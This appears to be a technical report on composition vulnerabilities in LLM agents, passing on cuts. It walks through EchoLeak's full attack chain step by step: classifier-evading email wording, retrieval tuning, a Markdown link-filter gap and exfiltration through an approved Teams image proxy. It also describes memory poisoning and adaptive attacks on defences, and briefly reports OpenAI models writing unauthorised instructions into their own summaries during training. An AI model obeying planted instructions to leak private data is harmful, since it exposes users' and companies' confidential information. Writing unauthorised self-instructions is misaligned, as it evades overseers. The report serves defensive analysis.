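# Composition vulnerabilities in LLM agents: how correct components combine into a data leak

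## What a composition vulnerability is

A composition vulnerability is a security weakness that exists only in the connection between components, so reviewing any one component alone would not reveal it. The idea is older than language models, but it matters a good deal for large language model (LLM) agents. In these programs, a model works through a user's task by choosing actions, such as searching a mailbox or opening a file, and responding to the results. The usual harm is a data leak. An agent holds private data, takes in text from many places, and produces output that other software displays, sends or stores. It can therefore expose private data to a stranger even when every component works as designed.

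Most of those parts are ordinary software. The model only takes in text and produces more text. A program called the controller assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the typical design, in which the controller builds the context from the user's prompts, the conversation history, and the model's earlier tool calls and their results. Tools are functions that the controller runs when the model outputs a call to them, for instance to send a message or fetch a web page. Retrieval finds documents related to the user's question and adds them to the context. A display formats the model's output with headings, links and images, and logs record all of this for the developers.

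Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, compress the core of this into one line:

a_t ~ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

The agent's next action a_t is a sample from the model f, given the user's prompt p, the record Tr of earlier actions and their results, and the stored memory M. The model receives all three as context, regardless of who wrote their contents.

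### An office assistant in five parts

Take an invented assistant for the staff of a company. Its designers gave each part a short specification.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Mail search | Return the messages in the user's own mailbox that are most relevant to the question |
| File search | Return passages from private files that the user has permission to open, and from no others |
| Model | Answer the user's question from the text in the context |
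| Answer window | Display the formatted answer, and load images only from hosts on an approved list |
| Log viewer | Keep every question, context and answer, and show them to signed-in developers |

Several of these are sensible security rules. The file search keeps employees out of files they aren't allowed to open, and the approved list stops the answer window from contacting arbitrary servers. But none of the five contains the rule the company presumably cares about most, that private data must not reach an outsider. The file search controls who may request a passage, but not where the passage goes afterwards. The answer window checks the host in an image's address, but not what the rest of the address contains or where that content came from.

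Suppose an outsider emails an employee about the renewal of a supplier's contract. The email contains plausible business text along with directions meant for an AI assistant. A week later, the employee asks the assistant where the renewal stands. The mail search returns the outsider's message because it is relevant. The file search returns a memo with the highest price the company would accept, which the employee is allowed to open. Both texts are now in the same context. The model follows the directions in the email and writes an answer that includes an image, with the price from the memo in the image's address. The image's host is on the approved list because the company uses that commercial image service for its newsletter. The service shows each customer the incoming requests for their own images, and the outsider is also a customer. When the answer window loads the image, the employee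 sees a correct answer with a small picture beside it, and the price appears in the outsider's request statistics.

A source is anything that can put text or data into the context. In this example, the sources are the mailbox and the file store. The outsider's email is untrusted content, which is text that someone other than the user or operator can write or alter. A sink is anything that carries output or requests to a place where another party may read them. The answer window is a sink, and so is the log viewer, because the developers who open it may have no right to the employee's files. The data path is the route from a source through the context to a sink. Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to a party not entitled to it.

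Siu and colleagues state the missing rule formally, under the name data isolation. When an agent calls a tool, then for every source s behind the data in the call and every destination s′ that receives it, the system's permissions must allow a flow from s to s′. Checking this takes a function that traces each piece of text back to its origins, and they present that function as an ideal which real systems can only approximate. If we count the image request as such a call, it is easy to see why no part of the office assistant could apply the rule. The file search has the origin of the price on record but not its destination, and for the answer window it is the other way round. (Noninterference, a stricter requirement from older security theory, would have secret inputs make no difference at all to what an outsider can observe.)

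### Why the model acts on a stranger's text

The chain depends on the model following instructions in an email. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that the model reads while doing someone else's task. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model.

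Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 and named it after SQL injection, an attack on databases, as he recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker who types SQL, a language for database queries, into a badly built web form can get the database to run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the structure of the command before the user's input goes in, so the database cannot parse the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this defence does not carry over to prompt injection. A parser can use SQL's grammar to separate code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

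Developers use role tags to mark one stretch of text as the user's words and another as the output of a tool, and vendors train models to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models follow these tags when they represent roles internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a classifier to predict, from the model's internal activations, which tag surrounded each token (a word or piece of a word). Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Under the correct tags, the classifier identified the model's reasoning as such with 85% probability. The figure was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged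 as the user's, so the style of the text outweighed the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent exfiltrate data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion, measured the same way, was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same vector space with no enforced separation between them. Failures may still be rare in such models, but how often they occur has to be measured.

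Measured rates of successful attack vary widely. The benchmark *INFUSE* (October 2026) found that 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent on average, across a mix of older and newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but on 3.77% of those that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In its September 2026 system card (a published account of a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen, on a benchmark built by the security firm Gray Swan. With fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the rest.

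A harder test in the same document had a very different result. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. With the extra safeguards against injection switched off, the attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of them. Anthropic rightly calls this a highly permissive test. A separate safety filter, meant to catch dangerous cybersecurity requests, was passing about 64% of requests to an older model, and every successful attack came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A filter added for a different purpose had therefore made the product less robust than its main model.

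Injected instructions are hard to screen out before they reach the model. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two injection detectors on pairs of professional emails that were identical except for one clause, which asserted authority in only one of them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. It is also hard to define what a filter should block, because some instructions from strangers are legitimate. A cooking assistant, for example, should follow a recipe's oven temperature. Siu and colleagues therefore count an event as indirect prompt injection only if an unauthenticated source caused the action and the action does not serve the user's task. Putting a confidential price into an image URL meets both conditions, but a filter that sees only the email cannot check whether the action serves the user's task.

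### Borrowed authority

Security engineers called this kind of problem a "confused deputy" long before LLMs. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

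The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy argues that it became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler its new permission, and that discovering this would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because other files in the directory were also sensitive. The underlying problem was that the compiler held authority from both the user and the system and could not specify which it was using. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

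The office assistant fits the description closely. It can open the employee's files, which the outsider cannot, and the email gets it to use that access for the outsider. David C thinks this is a better model of the problem than injection, but notes that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas an LLM is "inherently confusable", so they have to limit what it can do once confused. Siu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a signed-in user who gets an agent to fetch something that the user may not open, such as a salary table. Hardy's wider sense also covers outsiders.

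In June 2025, Willison described the conditions under which a confused agent leaks data, which he called the lethal trifecta: the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown such leaks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025 (the attack chain known as EchoLeak). The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the channel through which the data left. Willison points out that these fixes don't protect users who connect tools from different suppliers themselves, because no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

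The trifecta is a deliberately coarse test of capabilities. It identifies agents that could leak data, but it doesn't show which path the data would take or whether a control already blocks that path. A later design guideline, the Rule of Two, limits an agent to two of three similar properties at once.

### The attacker

This report assumes a weak attacker throughout: an outsider who can write to some source but has no account on the system and controls none of its components. The attacker can send an email, edit a public web page or file a support ticket, but cannot type to the assistant, read its answers, change its code or influence the model's training. They can also use public services, as the outsider in the example did by becoming a customer of the image host. Siu and colleagues consider a broader range of attackers, including malicious users of the agent itself. The narrower assumption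 leaves out real dangers, but it covers leaks that nearly anyone could cause because they require only an email.

This attacker has only partial knowledge of the target. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually do not know the deployment they are targeting and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, so a success rate from a trained attacker with 200 tries probably overstates the everyday risk. However, sending fifteen emails costs almost nothing.

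### Composition, chained defect or ordinary bug

A leak from an agent can be a composition vulnerability, a chained defect or an ordinary bug. The office assistant as described is a pure composition vulnerability, because every component meets its specification and the system still leaks. It would be a chained defect if the company had never approved the outsider's image host, but the answer window compared only the first part of a host's name with its list of approved hosts and so let a lookalike name through. By itself, that minor fault would only let a stray picture load. It becomes serious because a model upstream can put a confidential price into the picture's address. If instead the log viewer had no working sign-in page and anyone on the internet could open it, that would be an ordinary bug, because it would leak without a planted email or any help from the other components.

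These cases need different repairs. The log viewer's team can find that the sign-in is missing and add it. Correcting the comparison of host names breaks that chain, but the next small fault in the answer window will be just as dangerous. In the pure case, no team has a defect to correct, so someone with authority over the whole system has to change how the parts connect, for example by not loading images in answers that draw on both mail and private files.

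Where these lines fall depends on how one writes the specifications, and a critic could object that specifications can always be rewritten after the fact. The critic might say, for example, that the company should not have approved an image host that reports requests to any paying customer. That may be true, but the approval was right for a newsletter and became wrong when someone connected the answer window to a model that handles confidential text, much as Hardy's compiler became wrong when it gained a permission.

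It is harder to specify the model. If its specification were never to act on instructions in retrieved text, every successful injection would be a fault in the model, and none of the resulting leaks would be a pure composition vulnerability. But no vendor can meet that specification at present, so the rest of the system cannot rely on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current methods for separating instructions from data as best-effort heuristics, and the test results support that description. It is more useful to specify the model as a component that acts on planted instructions at some measured rate, perhaps low but above zero, and to call the leak a composition vulnerability when every other component has also met its specification.

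## One complete chain: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a chain of weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It let an outsider obtain an employee's private data by sending one email. Aim Labs, the research group of the security start-up Aim Security, found it in January 2025, and Microsoft has since fixed it. Its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. The chain closely resembles the one in the invented office assistant, except that Microsoft had already built several defences against this kind of attack, and the email got past all of them.

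*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's disclosure, describes each step. "Zero-click" means that the employee doesn't have to click on anything. They still have to ask Copilot a question, because that brings the email into the model's context.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

The first obstacle was a classifier, a model that Microsoft trained to recognise injected instructions and keep them away from Copilot's main model. Aim got past it by phrasing the email as requests to the employee who received it and never mentioning an AI. Ravia concedes that such an email is inherently difficult to detect, since its instructions could easily pass for instructions to a person. Microsoft (2025) calls classifiers of this kind probabilistic and says that its defences do not rely on blocking every injection. A missed injection is therefore acceptable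 only if some later component stops the data from leaving.

The email then sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot something. To answer, Copilot searches the employee's mail, files and Teams chats and adds the relevant passages to the context. According to Microsoft's security documentation for Copilot, the search returns only material the user already has permission to open. The email met that condition because it was in the employee's own mailbox. The permission rule does not depend on who wrote a passage, so Copilot relies on the classifier to keep hostile text out and on later components to keep the answer inside the company.

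The email also had to be relevant to the question. Many search systems of this type represent passages as points in a mathematical space, with similar meanings close together, and return the passages nearest to the question. An email about one subject would be retrieved only for questions about that subject. So Aim wrote a long email that the system would split into many passages, gave each passage a heading on a different routine topic, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the instructions under every heading. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia doesn't report how often this worked, and Aim didn't know which search method Copilot used.

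Once the email was in the context, the model followed the email's instructions. The context could include the whole chat history as well as the retrieved files. The model chose the most sensitive information it could find there and wrote that information into a web address on the attacker's server. The email also asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot did not mention it as a source, and the employee had no obvious way to learn that an outsider had influenced the answer.

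The next obstacle was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. In Markdown, a link's address can go beside the link's text, or a label can go there with the address given elsewhere. The filter recognised only the first form, although it needed to catch everything the display would turn into a link. At this stage Aim had a working leak, but only if the employee clicked the link.

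No click was needed with an image, because the browser requests images automatically, as in the office assistant example. The filter also covered images but had the same gap. Automatic loading is normal browser behaviour, and it is safe here only if something else has already checked the address.

The page's content security policy governed that check by telling the browser which hosts the page could load resources from. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3*, the standard for these policies, defines a setting that restricts where a page may load images from. Copilot's page used this setting, and the browser correctly blocked requests to the attacker's server. Ravia reproduces the list of permitted hosts, which has about thirty distinct entries. Nearly all are Microsoft's own services, and some entries cover every host under a domain. Such a list prevents leaks only if none of the permitted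 hosts passes what it receives to someone else.

Aim looked for one that did. A function of SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, would fetch an outside address, but only after the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service would fetch one without an invitation. When someone shares a link in Teams, this service fetches a picture from the linked page for a preview. Positive Security's *MS Teams* (2021) explains that Microsoft's servers fetch the picture and supply it from a Microsoft domain so that the outside website doesn't learn the reader's IP address. *Unable to load images in Link Unfurling Card* (tmbull, 2025), a developer's question on a Microsoft forum, shows the same service in routine use. This privacy feature is sensible as long as the address it fetches contains nothing secret.

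In EchoLeak, the browser requested an image from Teams, and the Teams service requested it from the attacker's server. The requested address contained the private data, so the data appeared in that server's log whether or not an image came back.

Accounts of this last step differ. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the Teams address an open redirect, which would mean that Teams told the browser to contact the attacker's server. The policy would have checked that second request as well. Ravia and *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) describe a server-side fetch, in which a service's own servers send a request to an address supplied by someone else. That version explains why the policy didn't help, since the browser contacted only a permitted host.

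### Disclosure, severity and exploitation

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) that the team had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. Aim found the chain in January and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found more problems in May. According to Windows Central, Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft made the vulnerability public on 11 June 2025.

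Gruss considered five months very long for a repair of this kind. It took that long partly because Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. That delay is unsurprising for a leak that runs through mail search, answer formatting, browser policy and Teams, although the novelty of the attack must also have slowed the repair.

The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), contains two severity scores on a scale from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave the vulnerability 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the database made its assessment independently. In both assessments, an attacker could work over a network, with no account and no action by the victim, and the loss of confidentiality was high. Only Microsoft judged that the harm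 extended beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could also alter some data. Under the scoring formula, the first of these judgments alone would raise 7.5 to 8.6, so most of the gap comes from whether the assessor counted effects across a component boundary.

Nobody has reported a real attack that used EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the vulnerability three days after disclosure. Microsoft's statement is somewhat credible because the stolen data would have passed through its own preview service, whose records it could presumably search. But neither Goldman nor Ravia describes how Microsoft reached its conclusion, and outsiders could not easily verify it.

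### Was every component correct?

Most of the components were correct. The search returned only what the employee was allowed to open, the browser loaded an image and enforced the policy it was given, and the preview service fetched a picture. The link filter is the clear exception, because it was supposed to remove outside links but left one kind in place, so on this account EchoLeak was a chained defect.

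The classifier is harder to judge. If it was specified to stop every injection, it failed. But Microsoft promises only that it will stop most of them, and by that standard one missed email is normal and only a high miss rate would show a defect.

It is also unclear whether a perfect link filter would have prevented the leak. Ravia says the filter was supposed to allow links to internal pages, and the Teams address in the final version of the attack began with a Microsoft host. If the filter judged addresses by host, it might have approved this one even in the notation it recognised. Ravia does not say whether Aim tried this. If it would have worked, the missed notation was unnecessary to the final attack, and EchoLeak is very close to a pure composition vulnerability.

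The preview service may also have been faulty, but the standard repair would not have stopped EchoLeak. In March 2021, Positive Security reported that a closely related function of the same service would fetch any address it received, including addresses inside Microsoft's own network. Microsoft closed the report without a fix, and the behaviour was unchanged when Positive Security retested it that December. The standard repair for this fault is to block internal addresses, but the attacker's server in EchoLeak had an ordinary public address, which a preview service has to be able to reach.

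A similar objection applies to the list of permitted hosts, which Willison calls "pretty wide". As with the office assistant's image host, the approval was reasonable for ordinary pictures and became a mistake only once a model could write the image addresses. A reviewer could not have seen this mistake from the list alone.

Ravia locates the central fault in the model and proposes a new term for it, "LLM scope violation". The term describes cases where instructions from an untrusted source make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an email from outside the company directed the model to information unrelated to the email. Ravia argues that a narrower name can lead to narrower defences, as when engineers distinguished stack overflows from other memory errors and then developed a specific protection against them. Ravia also makes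 a comparison with older software that amounts to Hardy's confused deputy.

Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name, because models have never been able to take into account where their text came from. The term does identify a useful warning sign, an email whose instructions call for data outside the email. But it is too broad to define a leak because it doesn't cover where the data goes. For example, a supplier's email that asks the reader to compare an invoice with the company's contract could lead Copilot to consult a private file, but nothing has leaked if only the employee sees the result. The data isolation rule of Siu and colleagues handles this case better because it covers the destination as well as the source.

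### Which repair would have been enough?

Aim's email had to get past every obstacle, so almost any single repair would have stopped it. A more useful test is whether the repair would also have stopped the attacker's next email. Aim's own work suggests how quickly an attacker can adapt. When the filter removed ordinary links, Aim wrote the link in a different notation. It then replaced the link with an image so that the user wouldn't have to click, and when the policy blocked the image, it found a way around the policy through SharePoint and then another through Teams.

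| Repair | Effect on Aim's email | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Train the classifier on this email | Stops it | The same request in other words |
| Teach the link filter the missed notation | Probably stops it | Other notations, and perhaps addresses on approved hosts |
| Remove the Teams preview host from the permitted list | Stops it | Leaks through other permitted hosts that fetch outside addresses |
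| Limit the preview service to links that people have shared in Teams | Stops it | The same leaks through other hosts |
| Never load an image from an address that the model wrote | Stops the automatic leak | Links that the user has to click |
| Keep outsiders' emails out of any context that holds private data | Stops it | Instructions in other sources that outsiders can write to |

The first four repairs block this variant of the attack. The last two block the data path at one end, so they don't depend on the attacker's wording or on which host relays the request. Of these two, banning model-written image addresses would probably have been the better single repair. It removes little functionality, because Copilot could still show pictures selected by its ordinary code, and it would have turned a zero-click leak into one that needs the employee's cooperation. Keeping outsiders' emails away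 from private data protects against more kinds of harm, but it also prevents legitimate work, such as comparing a supplier's offer with an internal budget.

Aim has given two different answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no admin setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, says organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If that is right, a version of the last repair was already available, though not by default.

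Neither the CVE record nor Aim's disclosure describes what Microsoft changed. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later case study based on public information, mentions that Copilot now strips images and links in the missed notation from incoming outside content. That change alone would close only one variant. Microsoft said in July 2025 that it also looks for variants of the problems people report to it. Even so, in June 2026 *SearchLeak* (Varonis, 2026) disclosed another chain in the same product family. This chain, which has since been fixed, sent data out through Bing, which was already on the list Ravia published.

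### The mitigations that Reddy and Gujral propose

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences with six parts of the attack in a table they describe as theoretical. The table's key refers to "our tests", but they state in their limitations section that they ran no experiments. The table therefore contains predictions, some of which are doubtful.

Their first proposal, prompt partitioning, combines two measures. The much stronger one is never to put outsiders' emails in the same context as internal documents, which would block this attack path. The other is to tag outside text and instruct the model not to obey anything inside the tags. This only makes the model less likely to obey, and the experiments by Ye and colleagues give little reason to trust tags on their own.

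For the display, Reddy and Gujral recommend a stricter content security policy that permits only the application's own hosts and has no entries covering a whole domain. But Microsoft owned the Teams preview host, so a policy could list it individually and still meet both conditions. Reddy and Gujral also advise sending permitted requests through an internal proxy, a server that fetches things on the browser's behalf, but the Teams service was already such a proxy. Blocking private network addresses at the proxy, as they suggest, would not have helped either, for the same reason that fixing the 2021 fault would not have.

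A better proposal is a signed media proxy, which fetches an image only if its address carries a valid signature from the application. This would have stopped EchoLeak, and the same attack through Bing or SharePoint, provided that every image had to pass through the proxy and the application signed only addresses chosen by its own code. Automatically signing every image in the model's answer would add no protection. Another proposal, removing the variable part of permitted addresses, would also have blocked the Teams request, which carried the attacker's address in that part. The attack would still work through a permitted host that accepted the outside address in another part of the request.

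The value of asking the user for approval depends on what the user sees, so this defense may be weaker than the table suggests. Reddy and Gujral imagine an approval prompt that names the attacker's website. In the final chain, however, the browser sent its request to Teams, so a simple approval prompt would have named a Microsoft host, and most employees would probably have agreed.

Reddy and Gujral's most effective proposal is to control retrieval by origin. Copilot would use internal sources by default, include outside ones only when the user asks for them, and never mix the two in one answer. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects, but in their table they predict that this defence fails against zero-click exfiltration. The text is more convincing than the table, because an email that never enters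 the context cannot instruct the model. However, the separation would have to cover the whole conversation, or the system would have to track where each earlier answer came from. An employee might ask about an internal project and then, in the same conversation, ask Copilot to summarise a supplier's email. The second answer would draw only on the email, but the context would still contain the first answer, and Ravia lists the chat history among the things that EchoLeak could leak.

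## How untrusted text and private data come to share one context

Strangers' text is hard to keep away from private data because an agent's input side is designed to bring relevant text together, whoever wrote it. EchoLeak depended on this, and any assistant that searches a mailbox works much the same way.

### What a search is supposed to return

Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program splits messages and files into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The index stores these lists, along with a record of who may open each passage. When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it in the same way, and the search compares the result with the stored lists, usually by cosine similarity. This score is higher the more closely two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The search returns the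 K passages with the highest scores, and the controller inserts them into the context. The experiments in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used a K of 5.

With access rights added, the specification fits on one line:

R(q, u) = the K passages D with the highest sim(E(q), E(D)), out of those that user u may open

Here q is the question, E is the embedding model and sim is the similarity measure. The formula doesn't include who wrote D. A company could store the sender's name beside each passage, but the search can rank passages and meet its specification without it.

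For most purposes that is the right specification. Many useful emails come from outsiders, and a search that hid a supplier's message from an employee asking about that supplier's contract would be broken. The office assistant's search is therefore correct to return both the outsider's email and the confidential memo next to it.

Ranking keeps out some hostile text. Chang and colleagues planted malicious passages in 11 standard test collections, one of which holds 8.8 million documents, and ordinary questions never retrieved them. Many earlier experiments had bypassed retrieval by placing the hostile text in the context from the start. But ranking depends on a passage's text, which the attacker writes. When the researchers added a short prefix tuned to a particular question, the search returned the planted passage almost every time, with eight different embedding models and for as little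 as $0.21 per question. The attacker has to guess the question and have access to the same embedding model, but doesn't need to see any of the other documents. Someone who emails a company about a contract renewal can easily guess one question that an employee will ask.

Private data can enter the context through a different search from the hostile text, and can arrive after it. An agent may search many times during one task, and each search is another chance to pick up injected content, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems. The planted text can also trigger the search for private data. In *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) connected two Llama 3.1 models to a mailbox and a cloud drive. The user asked only for a summary of an email. In 99% of 200 attempts, the email led the agent to find a file on the drive and send the password in it to the attacker.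 Those models are old, so the rate is weak evidence about current products. The order of events still matters, because the context held no private file when the user made the request, so a check then would have found nothing wrong.

### Who can write to each source

Mail is only one way in. The table lists the common sources, with the people who can put text into each.

| Source | Who can write to it | How the text reaches the context |
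|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | A search, or a request to summarise new mail |
| Calendar | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts | The agent looks up the user's schedule |
| Web page | Its owner, and often commenters and advertisers | A web search, or a request to read the page |
| Contact form, product review, support ticket | Any customer, and sometimes any visitor | A search of the company's knowledge base |
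| Shared file or code repository | Everyone with editing rights, and for public code anyone who can comment or propose a change | A file search, or a coding agent reading the project |
| Tool result | Whoever wrote the data that the tool returns | The controller adds it after each call |
| Stored memory | The agent, drawing on anything it has read | The controller loads it in later sessions |
| Summary of earlier work | The model, drawing on everything in the earlier context | It replaces the older text |
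| Link that pre-fills a prompt | Anyone who can show the user a link | The user clicks, and the text appears as the user's own message |

The weak attacker assumed in this report can reach most of these. Application logs also belong on the list if an agent reads them, since outsiders can often trigger log entries.

Reviews and support tickets can affect more people than an email, which sits in one person's mailbox. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that a single document in a shared knowledge base can affect every user whose question retrieves it. A defence that inspects only the user's message would miss that document.

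Tool results are easy to misjudge because reliable software can return text from an untrusted source. A calendar tool from a reputable supplier, for example, can return an invitation written by a stranger. A designer who sorts tools into trusted and untrusted ones has therefore assessed the software, but not who wrote the data it returns.

A link with a pre-filled query is unusual because the attacker's words appear to come from the user. SearchLeak, the later Copilot chain, used such a query.

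### How memory and summaries lose the author

Many assistants keep notes between conversations about the user's preferences, contacts and projects. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory in text files. For each task, the controller loads part of the memory into the context. The model can also edit the files as it works, so text it reads during one task can change the memory loaded for another task a month later.

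When a model saves information from an email as a note, the note may not record who sent it. Suppose a stranger's email claims that the user's accountant has a new address, and the model saves the address as a fact about the accountant. The note may omit the sender's name even though the mailbox still has it. A month later, the user asks the agent to send some tax records to the accountant. The request is genuine, and the context contains the note, which looks like the agent's own knowledge, but not the original email. A check for untrusted content in that session would find nothing, even though an outsider chose the address.

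Zhang and colleagues tested how often a single hostile email, placed among ordinary ones on a real mail server, can plant a false memory in an agent. To succeed, the attack had to get the false memory saved, keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply, and change the agent's behaviour in a later session. Across 56 test cases, it succeeded in 87.5% with OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Sonnet 4.6. Both models have newer successors, which may do better. The attacker was realistic in most respects, since they sent one email, saw no response and didn't know which model the victim used. However, the attacker first had to train an attack model on a local imitation of such agents, which takes far more skill than writing an email.

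Some of these agents also check the mailbox on a schedule and notify the user only when they find something urgent, so the user may never see a reply that could have revealed the attack. When several people share an agent's memory, an attack doesn't require an outsider. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites work in which users without special privileges poisoned the memory just by asking questions.

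Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, with links that opened an AI assistant and filled in a prompt. The prompt asked for a summary of the page, but it also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of reviewing links from email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 such prompts from 31 real businesses. Free software for making the buttons was already available. When the attack works, the assistant treats the planted memory as the user's own preference, and the user may not remember clicking the button weeks earlier.

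This is better evidence of attempts than of successes, because Microsoft counted prompts and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. It has added protections to Copilot, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. No one reported stolen data. But an assistant that saves a stranger's opinion of a company as the user's preference could presumably save a stranger's false contact details too. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a related threat model from the security firm Forcepoint that doesn't need a click. In it, an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and trusts it weeks later in unrelated tasks.

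Summaries can cause the same loss within a single task. When a long task fills the context, the agent replaces the older text with a summary, and a sentence from a stranger's email may reappear there in the model's own words. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that some models had written unauthorised instructions into such summaries during training. OpenAI found 27 of these summaries in one training run of an unreleased model, and at least one of the instructions changed later behaviour. The incident shows that a model can act on an instruction in a summary, although no outsider was involved in this case.

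### Tagging and screening outside text

Source tags and injection classifiers, two defences discussed in connection with EchoLeak, act on text as it enters the context. The tags mark text from outside, and the classifiers try to block hostile text.

A defence's measured performance depends heavily on the kind of test. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker studies the defence and keeps revising. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive tests on 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against Spotlighting, a tagging method, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95%. The team also tested four classifiers, including Google's Model Armor, and the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of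 the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked harmless, as the EchoLeak email did, so a stricter classifier would also have blocked more legitimate text.

After each attempt, these attackers saw the classifier's verdict and confidence score, which an outsider sending an email would not see. Only Model Armor among the four classifiers is proprietary, so an outsider could get similar feedback by practising on a private copy of one of the others, but would still have to work out which classifier the target uses.

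Later tests gave mixed results. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) presents a model that removes injected instructions from incoming text. Hand-written adaptive attacks succeeded against it less than 1% of the time, but an automated attacker sometimes got past it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations, in which every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Current commercial products can do much better. Anthropic recorded no successes in 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 in a web browser with its detectors and a separate check on the agent's actions switched on, but the attackers had developed those attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the new one. The Decoder also reports no successful attacks in a similar test of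 Anthropic's Opus 5, and reports that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Classifiers are still worth having, since Nasr and colleagues consider them easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated attacks. Against stronger attackers, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that lasting defences tend to rely on something the attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. That seems right, since an outsider controls every word of an email but can't easily turn it into an internal document. Tagging text with its source is weak because it relies on the model to act on the tag. Defences also can't use the source if a memory or summary has lost it, which may already have happened.

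### Why a small miss rate matters

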